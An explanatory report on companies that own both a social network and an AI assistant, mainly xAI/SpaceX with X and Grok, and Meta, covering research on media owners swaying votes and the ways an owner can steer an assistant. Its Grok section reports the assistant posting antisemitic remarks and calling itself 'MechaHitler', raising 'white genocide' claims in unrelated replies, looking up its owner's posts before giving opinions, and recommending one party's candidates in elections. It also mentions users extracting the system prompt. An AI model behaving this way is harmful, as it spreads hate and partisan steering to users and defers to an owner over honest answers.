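# Vertical Integration of Social Networks and AI Assistants and the Power to Persuade

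## What it means for one firm to own a social network and an AI assistant

In March 2025 xAI, the company that makes the AI assistant Grok, bought the social network X. Elon Musk controlled both companies, having founded xAI in 2023 and acquired X, then called Twitter, in 2022. xAI paid entirely in shares. Musk valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion ($45 billion less $12 billion of debt) and wrote that the deal would combine "the data, models, compute, distribution and talent", according to KSL's *Musk's xAI buys Musk's X social media platform for $33B*. In February 2026 SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, acquired xAI, and with it both X and Grok. The combined firm was reportedly valued at $1.25 trillion, according to Mogensen's *Elon Musk fuses SpaceX with xAI*.

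An AI assistant is a general-purpose conversational program that answers typed or spoken questions. It runs on a large language model, a system that has learned from enormous amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing. An integrated owner is a firm that controls both a social network (or messaging service) and the assistant embedded in it. This combination matters politically because many people learn about public affairs from what a network shows them, and a growing number ask an assistant about public affairs.

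SpaceX listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange in June 2026 (Nusca, 2026), but Musk kept control. SpaceX told investors in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that he would hold about 82.4% of the votes after the listing, mostly through a class of shares that carry ten votes each instead of one. That is enough to choose the board. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, through a similar share structure. One person at each firm can therefore ultimately decide how its network and assistant treat politics.

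The corporate structure may change again. SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the quarter to September lists a possible combination with Tesla, Musk's car maker, among the matters under evaluation. SpaceX's accounts already make it hard to separate the results of X and Grok. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the segment containing both, now called "Super Intelligence", had revenue of $7.56 billion that quarter. Much of the segment's growth came from renting data centers to Anthropic and Google (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Grok Bot is growing fast*), so the figure is a poor guide to what X and Grok earn.

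### Where people meet the assistants

On X, a user can tag Grok in a reply, and the assistant posts its answer in the thread, where anyone reading can see it. Users can also press a button on individual posts to have Grok explain them, or chat with it privately inside X. Grok has a separate app and website for people who don't use X. Its public replies are unusual because most assistants answer one person at a time, whereas many people can see Grok's answer to a single question under a popular post. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Merger Poses Bigger Threat to OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) noted when SpaceX took over that Grok had already made headlines for antisemitic responses.

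Meta has built its assistant, Meta AI, into WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook and Messenger. Users can reach it from the search bar or bring it into a group chat by typing its name. Meta AI also has its own app.

Both firms have since added agents, which are assistants that carry out multi-step tasks as well as answer questions. SpaceX's Grok Bot, launched in August 2026, browses websites, drafts emails and processes invoices, according to Osmonbekov. Meta followed in September with Muse, which "proactively helps people meet their goals and suggests ideas", according to the company's *Introducing Muse* (2026). A program that volunteers suggestions has more chances to raise a subject than one that waits for a question, though nothing about Muse's design makes politics one of those subjects.

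Other firms also own both a social network and an AI assistant. Google owns the video network YouTube and the assistant Gemini. Microsoft owns the professional network LinkedIn and the assistant Copilot. ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, runs TikTok's Chinese counterpart Douyin and the assistant Doubao. Tencent runs WeChat, China's dominant messaging app, and the assistant Yuanbao. OpenAI started with an assistant, ChatGPT, and has since moved towards social networking. In September 2025 it launched Sora, an app with a scrolling feed of AI-generated videos, and later that year it added group chats to ChatGPT, but neither gave it a network on the scale of X or Instagram.

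### How many people use them

SpaceX and Meta publish different kinds of counts over different periods, which matters for estimating how many people an owner could reach. The recent figures for Meta's services come from Veiga (2026), *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*, and from internal data reported in The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*.

| Service | Users | Date | Source |
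|---|---|---|---|
| X and Grok combined | about 550 million a month | 31 March 2026 | SpaceX |
| Grok's AI features, on X or elsewhere | about 117 million a month | 31 March 2026 | SpaceX |
| Grok Bot | 800,000 paying users a week | October 2026 | Osmonbekov |
| Facebook, Messenger, Instagram and WhatsApp combined | 3.64 billion a day | third quarter of 2026 | Veiga |
| Muse, accounts opened | more than 10 million (US and Canada) | October 2026 | Veiga |
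| Muse, people who prompt it | more than 3 million a week | within weeks of launch | The Information |

SpaceX's figure of 550 million counts everyone with an account who used X or Grok at least once in thirty days, adjusted so that people who used both are counted once. X alone can therefore have at most 550 million monthly users. The same filing gives a rough lower limit of about 433 million, because 117 million people used Grok's AI features and nearly all the rest must have used X. Social Media Today mistook the 550 million for the number of people on X, and contrasted it with the 600 million that X had claimed for the past two years.

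About one in five of the combined users used Grok's AI features in a given month. The number of people using them had risen by nearly a third in three months, from 89 million at the end of December. That growth may not have continued, since Barchart reported an estimate by Sensor Tower, which measures app use, that Grok's monthly users fell 5% in April and May from the quarter before.

The 117 million figure could overstate or understate Grok's political reach. It includes anyone who used Grok at least once in a month, so a person who asked for a single recipe counts as much as one who discusses the news with it every evening. But SpaceX identifies users by the requests that reach its servers, so the count probably leaves out people who only read answers that Grok posted under other people's questions. Nobody outside the company knows how many of these readers there are.

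Meta's four apps reach 3.64 billion people on an average day. Muse is far smaller, and an open account is weaker evidence of use than a weekly prompt. Meta AI falls between them in size. Its best-known figure is older and comes from Zuckerberg, who told shareholders in May 2025 that a billion people used it each month. That total includes people who came across the assistant while searching for something else in WhatsApp or Instagram, and it does not show how many users talk to it at length.

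An assistant can also grow very large without a social network. *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* compares Grok's 117 million monthly users with the more than 900 million weekly users that OpenAI reports for ChatGPT. The real gap is wider than these numbers suggest, because a service has fewer weekly users than monthly users. ChatGPT is therefore probably the first concern for anyone worried about the political influence of assistants in general. The advantage an owner gains from also having a network needs separate examination.

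### Vertical and parallel ownership

Vertical integration means that one firm owns successive stages of supply, as when a brewery buys pubs. Beer has to reach drinkers through pubs or similar outlets, and a brewery that owns pubs can give its own beer the best place at the bar and exclude rival beers.

X puts Grok in front of people who might never have looked for it. This worked at least in the early years, since most of xAI's usage up to the 2025 merger came through X, according to Axios' *AI eats social media as xAI swallows X*. Meta has the same advantage in WhatsApp, and competition authorities have examined its attempt to keep rival assistants out of that app.

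The brewery comparison leaves out that the network also supplies raw material. SpaceX describes X to investors as a "foundational distribution and data engine". Axios reported that xAI trained its models on all of X users' posts. Meta uses its own users' posts in the same way. Grok also draws on X for current information when it answers. The network therefore comes both before and after the assistant in the supply chain.

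A feed and an assistant can each influence what people think about immigration without relying on the other, so in this respect the arrangement is not vertical. Someone may see posts about a border bill at breakfast and ask an assistant in the evening what the bill would do. The arrangement resembles a newspaper owner buying the radio station in the same town. The paper does not supply the station with anything essential, but the owner gains a second way to influence many of the same people.

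The vertical link affects how many people use the assistant and whether competing assistants can reach them. The parallel link affects whether a person who consults two sources is getting independent ones. Both links are present when an X user sees a post and asks Grok whether it is true. The same firm's software chose the post and judges its accuracy. Only empirical evidence can show whether this makes people easier to persuade than either service would alone.

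### The terms that the evidence uses

An owner has a few main ways to influence what users read. One is the system prompt, the standing instructions that the owner gives the model before the user's first message and that the user usually does not see. The owner might use it to tell the model to keep answers short and to refuse to diagnose illnesses, and can rewrite it in minutes.

Post-training is slower but changes the model more deeply. After a model has learned from general text, the developer trains it further on examples of good behavior or on scores for how well it behaves. If raters compare thousands of pairs of answers about taxes and rents and regularly prefer the one that gives arguments on both sides, training on those preferences makes the model likely to give both sides even without an instruction to do so.

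On the network, the firm has corresponding control through feed ranking, the automated choice and ordering of the posts a user sees. A user may follow accounts that publish 2,000 posts a day but have time to read only 60. The ranking program scores each post, often by predicting whether the user will like it, reply to it or linger over it, and shows the highest-scoring posts first. If engineers change how much a predicted reply counts, the user sees a different 60 posts, even though the accounts have published the same 2,000.

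To find out how this affects opinions, researchers prefer a randomised experiment, in which chance decides who gets which treatment. For example, they might randomly assign half of 2,000 people to talk with an assistant that argues for a higher minimum wage and the other half to talk with it about cooking, then ask everyone whether they support the increase. Because the assignment is random, the two groups should differ on average only in the conversation they had. Comparing people who use Grok with people who don't is less reliable, since the two groups may have disagreed about politics from the start.

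Suppose 40% of the cooking group and 45% of the other group support the raise. The difference is 5 percentage points (pp), the unit for a gap between two percentages. Support in the other group is 12.5% higher, not 5% higher, because 5 is 12.5% of 40.

Many studies instead ask for a rating, say from 0 to 100. The standard deviation (SD) measures how spread out the ratings are. If they average 50 with an SD of 25 and follow a bell-shaped curve, about two-thirds of people fall between 25 and 75. A treatment that raises the average rating by 5 points has an effect of 5 ÷ 25 = 0.2 SD, which researchers can compare with a result from a study that used a seven-point scale. The same 5-point rise could mean that everyone moved up 5 points or that one person in ten moved up 50, and the political significance of those two changes is quite different.

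A confidence interval expresses how far chance could have distorted a result. In the minimum-wage example, with 1,000 people in each group, the standard error of the difference (its typical chance variation) is

√(0.40 × 0.60 / 1,000 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 1,000) ≈ 0.022, or 2.2 points.

The usual 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, which here gives a range of 0.7 to 9.3 points. If researchers repeated the experiment many times and computed the interval each time, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true effect. With 10,000 people in each group, the range would narrow to 3.6 to 6.4 points. So an estimated effect of 5 points can be fairly exact or can leave open anything from almost no effect to a very large one, depending on the size of the study.

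To sway an election, a firm that owns both a social network and an AI assistant would first have to steer the assistant, the feed or both. Enough people would then have to encounter the steered material, some of them would have to change their minds, and the change would have to last until they vote. Any one of these steps can greatly reduce the total effect. For example, if an assistant moves opinion by 5 points among the people who discuss politics with it, but only one adult in a hundred does so, national opinion moves by 0.05 points.

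## How earlier media owners changed coverage and votes

### Western Union and the Associated Press

Alliances between a company that carries news and one that supplies it go back at least to the 1860s. In 1866 Western Union absorbed its two largest rivals and came to control most of the American telegraph. The Associated Press (AP), a group of associations through which newspapers shared the cost of gathering news, depended on the telegraph to deliver its reports. Western Union agreed to carry AP's reports at reduced rates and to stay out of news gathering. In return, AP's members agreed to send their news over Western Union's lines and not to help competing telegraph companies. Newspapers outside AP paid more for a more limited service. Western Union and AP had different owners, so this was a contractual alliance rather than vertical integration, but it hurt rivals in much the same way.

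The presidential election of 1876 is the usual example of such an alliance being used politically. William Henry Smith, who ran the western branch of AP from Chicago, was an old friend of the Republican candidate, Rutherford B. Hayes. Their surviving letters show that Smith promoted Hayes's nomination and advised on the campaign. Hayes later put Smith in charge of the Chicago customs house. William Orton, Western Union's president, was also a Republican. The legal scholar Tim Wu writes in *The Master Switch* (2010) that Western Union let Hayes's side read Democratic telegrams, but that is harder to establish. Congress obtained some 30,000 telegrams from the company after the election, and the company burned most of them once Congress had returned them. In the best-known surviving telegrams, which the *New York Tribune* decoded and printed in 1878, associates of the Democratic candidate, Samuel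 Tilden, discussed buying electoral votes.

Tilden won the popular vote by about 250,000 but finished one electoral vote short of a majority, with 20 in dispute. A commission of fifteen politicians and judges split 8 to 7 along party lines and awarded all 20 to Hayes. His official margin in South Carolina, one of the disputed states, was under 1,000 votes, so even a very weak influence from friendly news reports could in principle have decided the presidency. Historians can document the sympathies of the men in charge of those reports, but they cannot show that the reports changed the result. There were no opinion polls. AP's reports went to papers in every part of the country, so there is no comparable group of voters who went without them, and Democratic papers printed the same dispatches next to their own commentary.

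Researchers have been better able to measure the influence of later owners because, in some places, accidents of business or terrain determined who received an owner's output. Economists call this a natural experiment. It is weaker than random assignment because researchers must argue that the accident was unrelated to local politics, but it provides a comparison group, which the 1876 case lacks.

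### Sinclair's purchases and the content of local news

The clearest evidence that an owner changes coverage comes from American local television. Sinclair Broadcast Group, which owned 193 stations in 2017, requires its stations to air conservative commentaries that it supplies. In September 2017 it completed its purchase of 14 stations from Bonten Media Group, ten of which broadcast their own local news. In *Local News and National Politics*, Martin and McCrain (2019) compared the newly bought stations with others in the same cities before and after the sale, using transcripts from 743 stations divided into 7.4 million segments of two and a half minutes.

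This comparison rules out two alternative explanations. Looking at the change within each station removes any difference that existed before the purchase, such as a more conservative audience that might have attracted Sinclair. Comparing stations in the same city accounts for changes in the news between summer and fall, because competitors covered the same events. Over the period, competitors cut national politics by about 1.3 percentage points of airtime, while the stations Sinclair bought raised it by about 1.7. The difference of 3 points is the estimated effect of the new owner, equal to a quarter of the airtime a typical station gave national politics. Local politics lost about 1.5 points.

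Martin and McCrain measured slant by checking whether a station's wording resembled that of Republicans or Democrats in Congress. Relative to their competitors, the stations Sinclair bought shifted right by 0.023 on a scale from −1 to 1. That is small by the standards of Congress but about one standard deviation among local stations, which differ little from each other. Nearly all of the gap opened because the competitors' language moved left that fall while the purchased stations' language stayed about the same. The estimate still measures Sinclair's effect if the purchased stations would otherwise have moved with their competitors, as they had until the sale. It is imprecise because Sinclair bought only ten stations, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.003 to 0.043, or from a barely visible shift to about two standard deviations.

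The change was not a response to viewer demand. Audiences at the purchased stations fell by around 600 households per program, a drop statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the data rule out a gain of more than about 700. Stations that Sinclair had owned for longer drew about 7,000 fewer households than their competitors in the same city. Sinclair's motive may still have been partly financial, since it can run a segment made in one studio in dozens of cities. The purchased stations increased their coverage of scandals around President Trump about as much as their coverage of foreign policy, which fits cost-cutting better than a wish to protect a Republican president.

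Martin and McCrain measured what stations broadcast and how many households watched, but had no data on votes. The best evidence about the effect on votes comes from a new channel rather than a change of owner.

### Fox News and the vote

Rupert Murdoch launched Fox News in October 1996. Cable systems could carry only a limited number of channels, and Fox had to negotiate with each cable company separately, so neighboring towns received it in different years. By November 2000 it was available in about 20% of towns. In *The Fox News Effect*, DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007) compared the change in the Republican vote share between 1996 and 2000 in 9,256 towns with and without the channel. They estimated that Fox added 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points to the Republican share where it was available, or about 200,000 votes nationwide, in an election that George W. Bush won by 537 votes in Florida.

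Before any adjustment, Republicans gained less in towns with Fox (5.9 points) than in towns without it (7.1 points). The positive effect appears only after adjusting for location, population and the size of the cable system, because Fox reached larger and more urban places first. DellaVigna and Kaplan found no effect in an earlier draft. Their final result is credible mainly because of two checks. Among towns in the same district with similar cable systems, earlier voting did not predict which would get Fox, and the towns that later got it had shown no unusual swing to the Republicans in elections before the channel existed. The Republican vote for the Senate also rose by 0.7 points, although Fox barely covered most of those races. This suggests that viewers became more conservative in general, not just more favorable to Bush.

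The effect on a town averages over many people who never watched. To estimate the effect on viewers, researchers calculate a persuasion rate, the share of people who meet a message, and did not already agree with it, whose vote it changes:

persuasion rate = (change in vote share ÷ change in share of people watching) ÷ share not already voting that way.

Suppose half the voters in a town are already Republican, and the channel's arrival leads 10% of the town to watch and raises the Republican share by half a point. The persuasion rate is 0.5 ÷ 10 ÷ 0.5, or 10%. If only 3% watch, the same half point implies a rate of about 33%. DellaVigna and Kaplan report a wide range, from 3% to 28%, because the rate depends on how many people count as viewers. Around 17% of people recalled watching Fox in the past week, but only 3.5% recorded a full half hour of it in a diary.

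Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, found that nearly 40% of the towns DellaVigna and Kaplan had counted as lacking Fox in 2000 in fact had it. With better records, the estimate for 2000 falls to between 0.26 and 0.36 percentage points, about half the original.

By 2008 almost every cable system carried Fox, so Martin and Yurukoglu compared places by Fox's channel number rather than by whether they had Fox. People who flick through channels usually start low and stop early, so they watch a channel more at position 25 than at position 65. (Regulators attached a condition about channel position to Comcast's takeover of NBCUniversal.) Cable companies often numbered channels in the order they added them, which had little to do with local politics. Fox's position did not predict how a county had voted in 1996. It also did not predict how much local satellite subscribers watched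 Fox, and satellite channel numbers are the same nationwide.

A typical difference in channel position changed average viewing by about 2.5 minutes a week, which in turn changed the Republican presidential vote by 0.3 points among the people whose viewing it affected. The average probably combines a few people who became regular viewers with many who did not watch at all, which would help explain such a large effect from so little viewing. The direct relationship between channel position and votes is easier to judge. Among places in the same state, a move from position 65 to position 25 is associated with about 1.1 more points for the Republican John McCain in 2008. The difference falls to 0.6 points when comparing only places in the same county, and chance becomes a more plausible explanation.

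Martin and Yurukoglu then built a mathematical model in which people prefer news that matches their views, and their views drift towards what they watch. They calculated that if cable systems had never carried Fox, the Republican vote share would have been 0.46 points lower in 2000, 3.59 points lower in 2004 and 6.34 points lower in 2008. Yurukoglu told the American Economic Association that the effect was "larger than we expected". The figure for 2000 agrees with the corrected town data. The later figures are much less certain because they depend on how the model accumulates small changes over eight years, and no comparison of places with and without Fox can confirm them.

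Martin and Yurukoglu used the same model to make a rare estimate of how much joint ownership would add to media owners' influence on votes. They calculated how far each of the three channels could move the Republican vote share by switching from the slant that most helps Republicans to the one that most helps Democrats, then repeated the calculation for a single owner of all three.

| Owner controls | 2000 | 2004 | 2008 |
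|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 3.2 pp | 14.6 pp | 18.6 pp |
| Fox News | 1.3 pp | 9.6 pp | 15.7 pp |
| MSNBC | 0.8 pp | 4.1 pp | 5.6 pp |
| All three | 4.7 pp | 21.2 pp | 28.9 pp |

These figures are worst cases because they assume an owner who cares only about votes. A single owner of all three channels would have far more power than the owner of any one, but less than the sum of the three separate figures, which is about 40 points in 2008. One likely reason is that the channels compete for the same viewers, and someone already persuaded by one channel can't be persuaded again by another. A firm that owns a feed and an assistant with overlapping users may face the same limit.

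### Berlusconi, NTV and Israel Hayom

Silvio Berlusconi's private television network, Mediaset, apparently won him votes in Italy without political content. It spread across the country in the early 1980s with films, game shows and other light entertainment, and carried no news programs until 1991, when nearly all Italians could already receive it. *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2019) compares places that got the signal early with places that got it later. Much of the difference in timing came from hills that blocked the signal to some towns but not their neighbors. When Berlusconi first ran for office in 1994, his party did about 1 percentage point better in the towns with early access.

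The gap lasted for five elections. Heavy viewers account for most of it, especially people who were very young or elderly when the network arrived. Those who had watched as children scored lower on tests of cognitive skill as adults and were less involved in civic life, which Durante and colleagues believe made them more receptive to a populist. Berlusconi's party wrote simpler manifestos than its rivals, and he used more everyday words on television than nearly any other politician, according to Good Authority's *Junk television promoted populist politics long before Fox News and Trump*. In a 2006 survey, people in the areas with early access also held different basic values, which suggests another way the network may have influenced votes. Either way, Mediaset's scripts in 1984 contained little political slant.

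Of these cases, Russia had the largest effect on votes. In the parliamentary election of December 1999, the state-influenced national channels backed Unity, a new party allied with Vladimir Putin, then prime minister. NTV, owned by the businessman Vladimir Gusinsky, was the only national channel independent of the government, and it favored the opposition. It reached about three-quarters of the population, largely through transmitters that Soviet planners had built for an educational channel. In *Media and Political Persuasion*, Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya (2011) argued that among otherwise similar areas, it was close to accidental which ones received NTV. Where people could receive it, Unity's share of the vote was 8.9 points lower, the main opposition parties' share was 6.3 points higher and turnout was 3.8 points lower. Unity won only about 23% of the vote nationally, so 8.9 points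 was a very large share of its support.

People who watch an opposition channel may already have disliked the government, so the researchers also used a survey that had asked the same people, a month before the election, how they planned to vote. Among people with the same earlier intentions, those who watched NTV were more likely to vote for the opposition. The state-controlled gas company Gazprom took over NTV in 2001.

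Sheldon Adelson, an American casino owner, launched the free newspaper *Israel Hayom* in 2007. It gave consistently friendly coverage to Benjamin Netanyahu, the leader of the Likud party, and within a few years it was the most widely read paper in Israel. Grossman, Margalit and Mitts (2022), in *How the Ultrarich Use Media Ownership as a Political Investment*, tracked local exposure to the paper from its launch and compared changes in voting between places with more and less exposure. They concluded that the paper moved a significant number of votes, mainly to Netanyahu and Likud. This comparison is less secure than those based on Italian hills or Soviet transmitters, because publishers choose where to hand out copies and people choose whether to take one. Following the same places over time helps, but it can't fully rule out that the paper spread fastest where Likud was about to grow anyway.

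### Owners against audiences

*What Drives Media Slant?* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2010) presents the best evidence that owners matter little. It compares the language of 433 American daily newspapers (74% of national daily circulation) to that of Republicans and Democrats in Congress. In 2005, for example, congressional Republicans used the phrase "death tax" 365 times and Democrats only 35 times, preferring "estate tax". So a newspaper that wrote "death tax" more often scored further to the right.

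Newspapers leaned right in conservative areas and left in liberal ones, even when the same company owned them. Differences in readers' politics accounted for about 22% of the variation in slant between papers in the same state, and differences between owners accounted for about 4%. Given the margin of error, the owners' share could be zero or as high as about 13%, but the data are inconsistent with owners and readers mattering equally. Owners' political donations did not predict their papers' slant.

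To account for the possibility that newspapers had shaped their readers' politics, Gentzkow and Shapiro also used church attendance, which predicts how an area votes but is unlikely to depend on what the local paper prints. They still found a connection between readers' politics and newspapers' slant. On average, a paper's slant was close to the level that would earn it the most money. Moving one standard deviation away from that level would have cut a typical paper's profit before fixed costs by about 18%, though that estimate is rough.

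This is consistent with the Sinclair finding because the two findings concern different questions. Gentzkow and Shapiro explain why several hundred papers differ from one another. Most of them belonged to commercial companies that wanted to sell copies in their own towns, so a handful of owners with strong political aims would add little to the total variation even if they changed their own papers drastically. Martin and McCrain followed the same stations through a change of owner, and the new owner had a known political line.

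The measures also covered different material. Gentzkow and Shapiro left out AP stories and tried to leave out opinion pieces, to measure what each paper's own reporters wrote. Sinclair's compulsory segments come from headquarters, and many are commentary. The newspaper data would therefore capture little of the influence of an owner who worked mainly through editorials or shared copy.

Gentzkow and Shapiro acknowledge that a newspaper's overall slant can match its readers' views while its coverage of one subject serves its owner. They cite research by Gilens and Hertzman, which found that newspapers covered the Telecommunications Act of 1996 more favorably when their parent companies stood to profit from it. They also warn that their finding may not apply where institutions differ, as in Berlusconi's Italy. Both exceptions are relevant to a company that owns both a social network and an AI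 assistant. Technology companies have strong interests in a few policies, such as AI regulation and competition law, that most users rarely think about.

### When an owner's politics get through

Audiences can discipline an owner only if they notice the slant, dislike it and have an alternative. Russians who could not receive NTV had no other national channel that opposed the government. In the United States, DellaVigna and Kaplan found that Fox had less effect in towns with more cable channels and in Republican districts, where fewer people remained to be convinced. In Italy, the main public channel's news moved to the right after Berlusconi became prime minister again in 2001. Durante and Knight (2012) found in *Partisan Control, Media Bias, and Viewer Responses* that left-leaning viewers switched to a public channel that still matched their views, which reduced how much of the new slant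 they saw.

Bundling weakens that discipline because people watch local news for weather, crime and sports as well as politics, and may put up with two minutes of commentary they would never have chosen. This probably helps explain why Sinclair's new stations lost so few viewers.

Some owners also accept losses to gain influence. *Israel Hayom* gave its copies away and lost about 730 million shekels, or some $190 million, between 2007 and 2014, according to the newspaper *Haaretz*. Fox is a less certain case. In Martin and Yurukoglu's model, a more centrist Fox would have gained 35 minutes of viewing per person per week in 2008, on top of about 60. But Murdoch may not have given up profit for politics, since cable companies may pay more for a channel with a distinctive and loyal audience. In the model, moving Fox further right in 2008 would have reduced Republican votes overall, because it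 would have driven away the liberal viewers it might have persuaded. A change of slant can also have very little effect when the audience is small. The model's estimate for the effect of MSNBC's turn to the left is 0.09 points in 2008.

### What carries over to an AI assistant

The effect of placement carries over most directly from earlier media to AI assistants. Fox gained viewers from a lower channel number, and Meta AI gains users from its place in WhatsApp's search bar. Bundling also carries over, and its effect may be stronger, because people use an assistant for recipes, homework and travel plans and might not leave over how it treats a tax bill. An assistant's owner can also change its answers centrally, as Sinclair does with its segments, without first replacing any local journalists.

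AI assistants are more like American newspapers than Russian television in 1999 because their users have alternatives. Anyone who distrusts Grok can open ChatGPT within a minute. But the research on audiences assumes that people have some idea of a source's politics. Viewers could see that Fox was conservative, and many liberals stayed away. Someone who has read only one answer about a border bill has much less evidence of the assistant's politics.

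Broadcasters also had to choose one slant for everybody, so they had to trade off keeping viewers against persuading them. An assistant writes a separate reply for each person and can respond to that person's objections. In principle, it could favor a candidate when talking to undecided voters and stay neutral with committed opponents, who would then have no reason to leave. We can't tell from the studies of newspapers and television how well that would work.

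The studies of earlier media owners also relied on a public record of coverage. Martin and McCrain bought transcripts of what every station had aired, and Gentzkow and Shapiro searched newspaper archives. Grok's replies on X leave a comparable record, but normally only the user and the company have a copy of a private conversation with Grok or Meta AI. Researchers can ask an assistant the same political question hundreds of times and score the answers, but those answers may differ from the ones it gives a user whose posts, contacts and past questions the company already holds.

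## How an owner can steer what an assistant says

The owner of an AI assistant can make some answers more likely than others, but it can't dictate the exact words, as Sinclair can when it sends its stations a script, because the model composes a new answer each time. The owner can influence answers through the text the model learns from, the post-training that follows, the system prompt, the sources the model searches, and the questions it declines. The times below are typical but vary by company.

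| Point of control | Time to take effect | Who can change it | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Months, with the next model | Data and research teams | Almost nothing |
| Post-training | Days to weeks | A small research team and whoever writes its guidelines | Different answers, with no stated cause |
| System prompt | Minutes | Anyone with access to the code | The text, if the company publishes it or users extract it |
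| Sources searched | Minutes to days | Engineers who run the search tool, and outsiders who publish pages | The links in an answer, but not the pages it ignored |
| Refusals | Minutes for a filter, weeks for retraining | Policy staff and engineers | Each refusal, but not the overall pattern |

### Training data and post-training

An owner could change the web pages, books and posts that a model learns from by dropping some publications, adding others, or repeating favored material so that it counts for more. In June 2025 Musk went further, writing that xAI would use Grok to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge", correct its errors and train the next model on the result. xAI does not publish its training text, so outsiders can't check how much of this it did.

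Training data is a slow and clumsy way to change a particular political answer. Training a large model takes months and involves many employees, and what a model writes about rent control draws on thousands of scattered documents. An owner also inherits leanings that nobody at the firm chose. In *Clash of Languages*, Wang (2026) had 11 models from five countries write about 74,000 passages on 14 social and political topics in 16 languages. The language of the question explained about five times as much of the variation in the models' supposedly neutral passages as the choice of model did. When the models wrote one passage for a position and one against it, about one pair in seven was lopsided. These pairs were concentrated on gender, immigration and climate change, and all 11 models leaned the same way. Their makers do not share an owner or a political program, so the common pattern probably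 comes from shared training text or similar habits in post-training.

Post-training gives an owner more precise control. A handful of people can rewrite the guidelines that the company's raters follow, and the next round of training can change the assistant's answers within weeks. Some companies publish the principles behind their guidelines, but outsiders normally can't see the scored examples used to train the assistant to apply them.

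When the *Washington Post* put political questions to several models, OpenAI's model gave one-sided, left-leaning answers to 80% of them, while Google's Gemini presented arguments from both sides more than 90% of the time, according to Digital Trends. Both firms train on much the same public web, so the gap suggests that the choices they make after that matter a great deal. If Google can train a model to present both sides, a firm that preferred one side could presumably train a model to favor it.

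### The system prompt and Grok's failures in 2025

Grok's system prompt is unusually well documented because its failures were so public. In February 2025, users got Grok to display its instructions and found one to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI removed the line and blamed an employee who had acted without approval.

At about 3:15 a.m. on May 14, someone at xAI changed the prompt of the Grok account that replies to posts on X. Grok then began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, including, according to VentureBeat, one about why business software is hard to replace. xAI said that the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", violated its policies and bypassed its review process. It did not name the person responsible or publish the wording of the change. The Decoder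 (2025) pointed out that xAI had given a similar explanation in February.

xAI promised three remedies. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Musk had himself promoted similar claims about South Africa, which gives him a possible motive but doesn't show who edited the prompt. The incident does establish that one person could change what Grok told X users within hours. People noticed because the replies were so out of place. If the instruction had applied only to questions about South Africa, it might have stayed in place for much longer.

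The next failure followed a change that xAI did publish. Over the July 4 weekend, xAI added an instruction that Grok should "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" (Czopek, 2025: *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). On July 8, Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed the instruction the same day (NPR, 2025: *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*) and paused Grok's replies that evening.

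xAI's own explanation pointed to a different cause. It said that an update late on July 7 had accidentally brought back a set of old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The Grok account listed the lines it held responsible in a statement that the programmer Willison (2025) reprinted. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to keep the reply engaging. The result, by this account, was that Grok went along with hateful posts in a thread instead of declining to answer. Musk put it more briefly and said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

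Willison then noticed that the line about offending people did not appear in xAI's published prompt history. Staff were copying prompts to the public page by hand, so the page could differ from what Grok was using. SpaceXAI, as the company now calls itself on GitHub, still listed the page in August 2026, after the change of ownership. The page is more than most AI companies offer, but readers have to trust that it is complete.

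The July episode also shows that a system prompt is an imprecise way to control a model. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models do not "precisely understand their system prompts". xAI told its assistant to be blunt, and the assistant praised Hitler, which embarrassed the company and served no political purpose that its owner could have had.

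A smaller change that week looks more deliberate. A user complained that Grok had named misinformation and the polarization it causes as the greatest threat to Western civilization. Musk apologized for the "idiotic response" and said he would fix it in the morning. The next day Grok's answer was low birth rates, a subject Musk has talked about for years. This is about as close as the public record comes to showing an owner personally changing a political answer.

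At around the same time, users of the new Grok 4 found that it sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before giving its opinion on subjects such as the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. The published prompt contained no instruction to do this. xAI said the model had reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own and that xAI had built it, so it looked for what the company or Musk had said. xAI then added an instruction for Grok to reach its own conclusions. If this explanation is right, an assistant can defer to its owner without being told to, because it has learned who the owner is.

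### The sources a model searches

When someone asks about a current event, an assistant usually writes search terms, reads some of the pages the search returns and bases its answer on them. The owner can change how the search tool ranks pages, block sites, pay publishers for access or add its own social network as a source.

Two weeks before the American midterm elections of November 2026, the research group Convovo and Tapan Parikh of Cornell University asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in 479 races for Congress and governor. They asked each model three times per race, giving only the name of the race and telling it to pick a single candidate and not to hedge. They used the API, the interface software developers use to send questions to a model, and left web search on. When the models picked a candidate from one of the two main parties, Grok chose the Republican 92%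 of the time and GPT chose the Democrat 97% of the time.

These percentages leave out refusals. In *AI也有政黨傾向？*, 林 (2026) counted 375 refusals by Grok and 313 by GPT in the study's public data, out of 1,437 answers each. With refusals included, Grok recommended a Republican in 66% of its answers and GPT recommended a Democrat in 75%. The gap is still very large. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the two models agreed in fewer than one race in ten.

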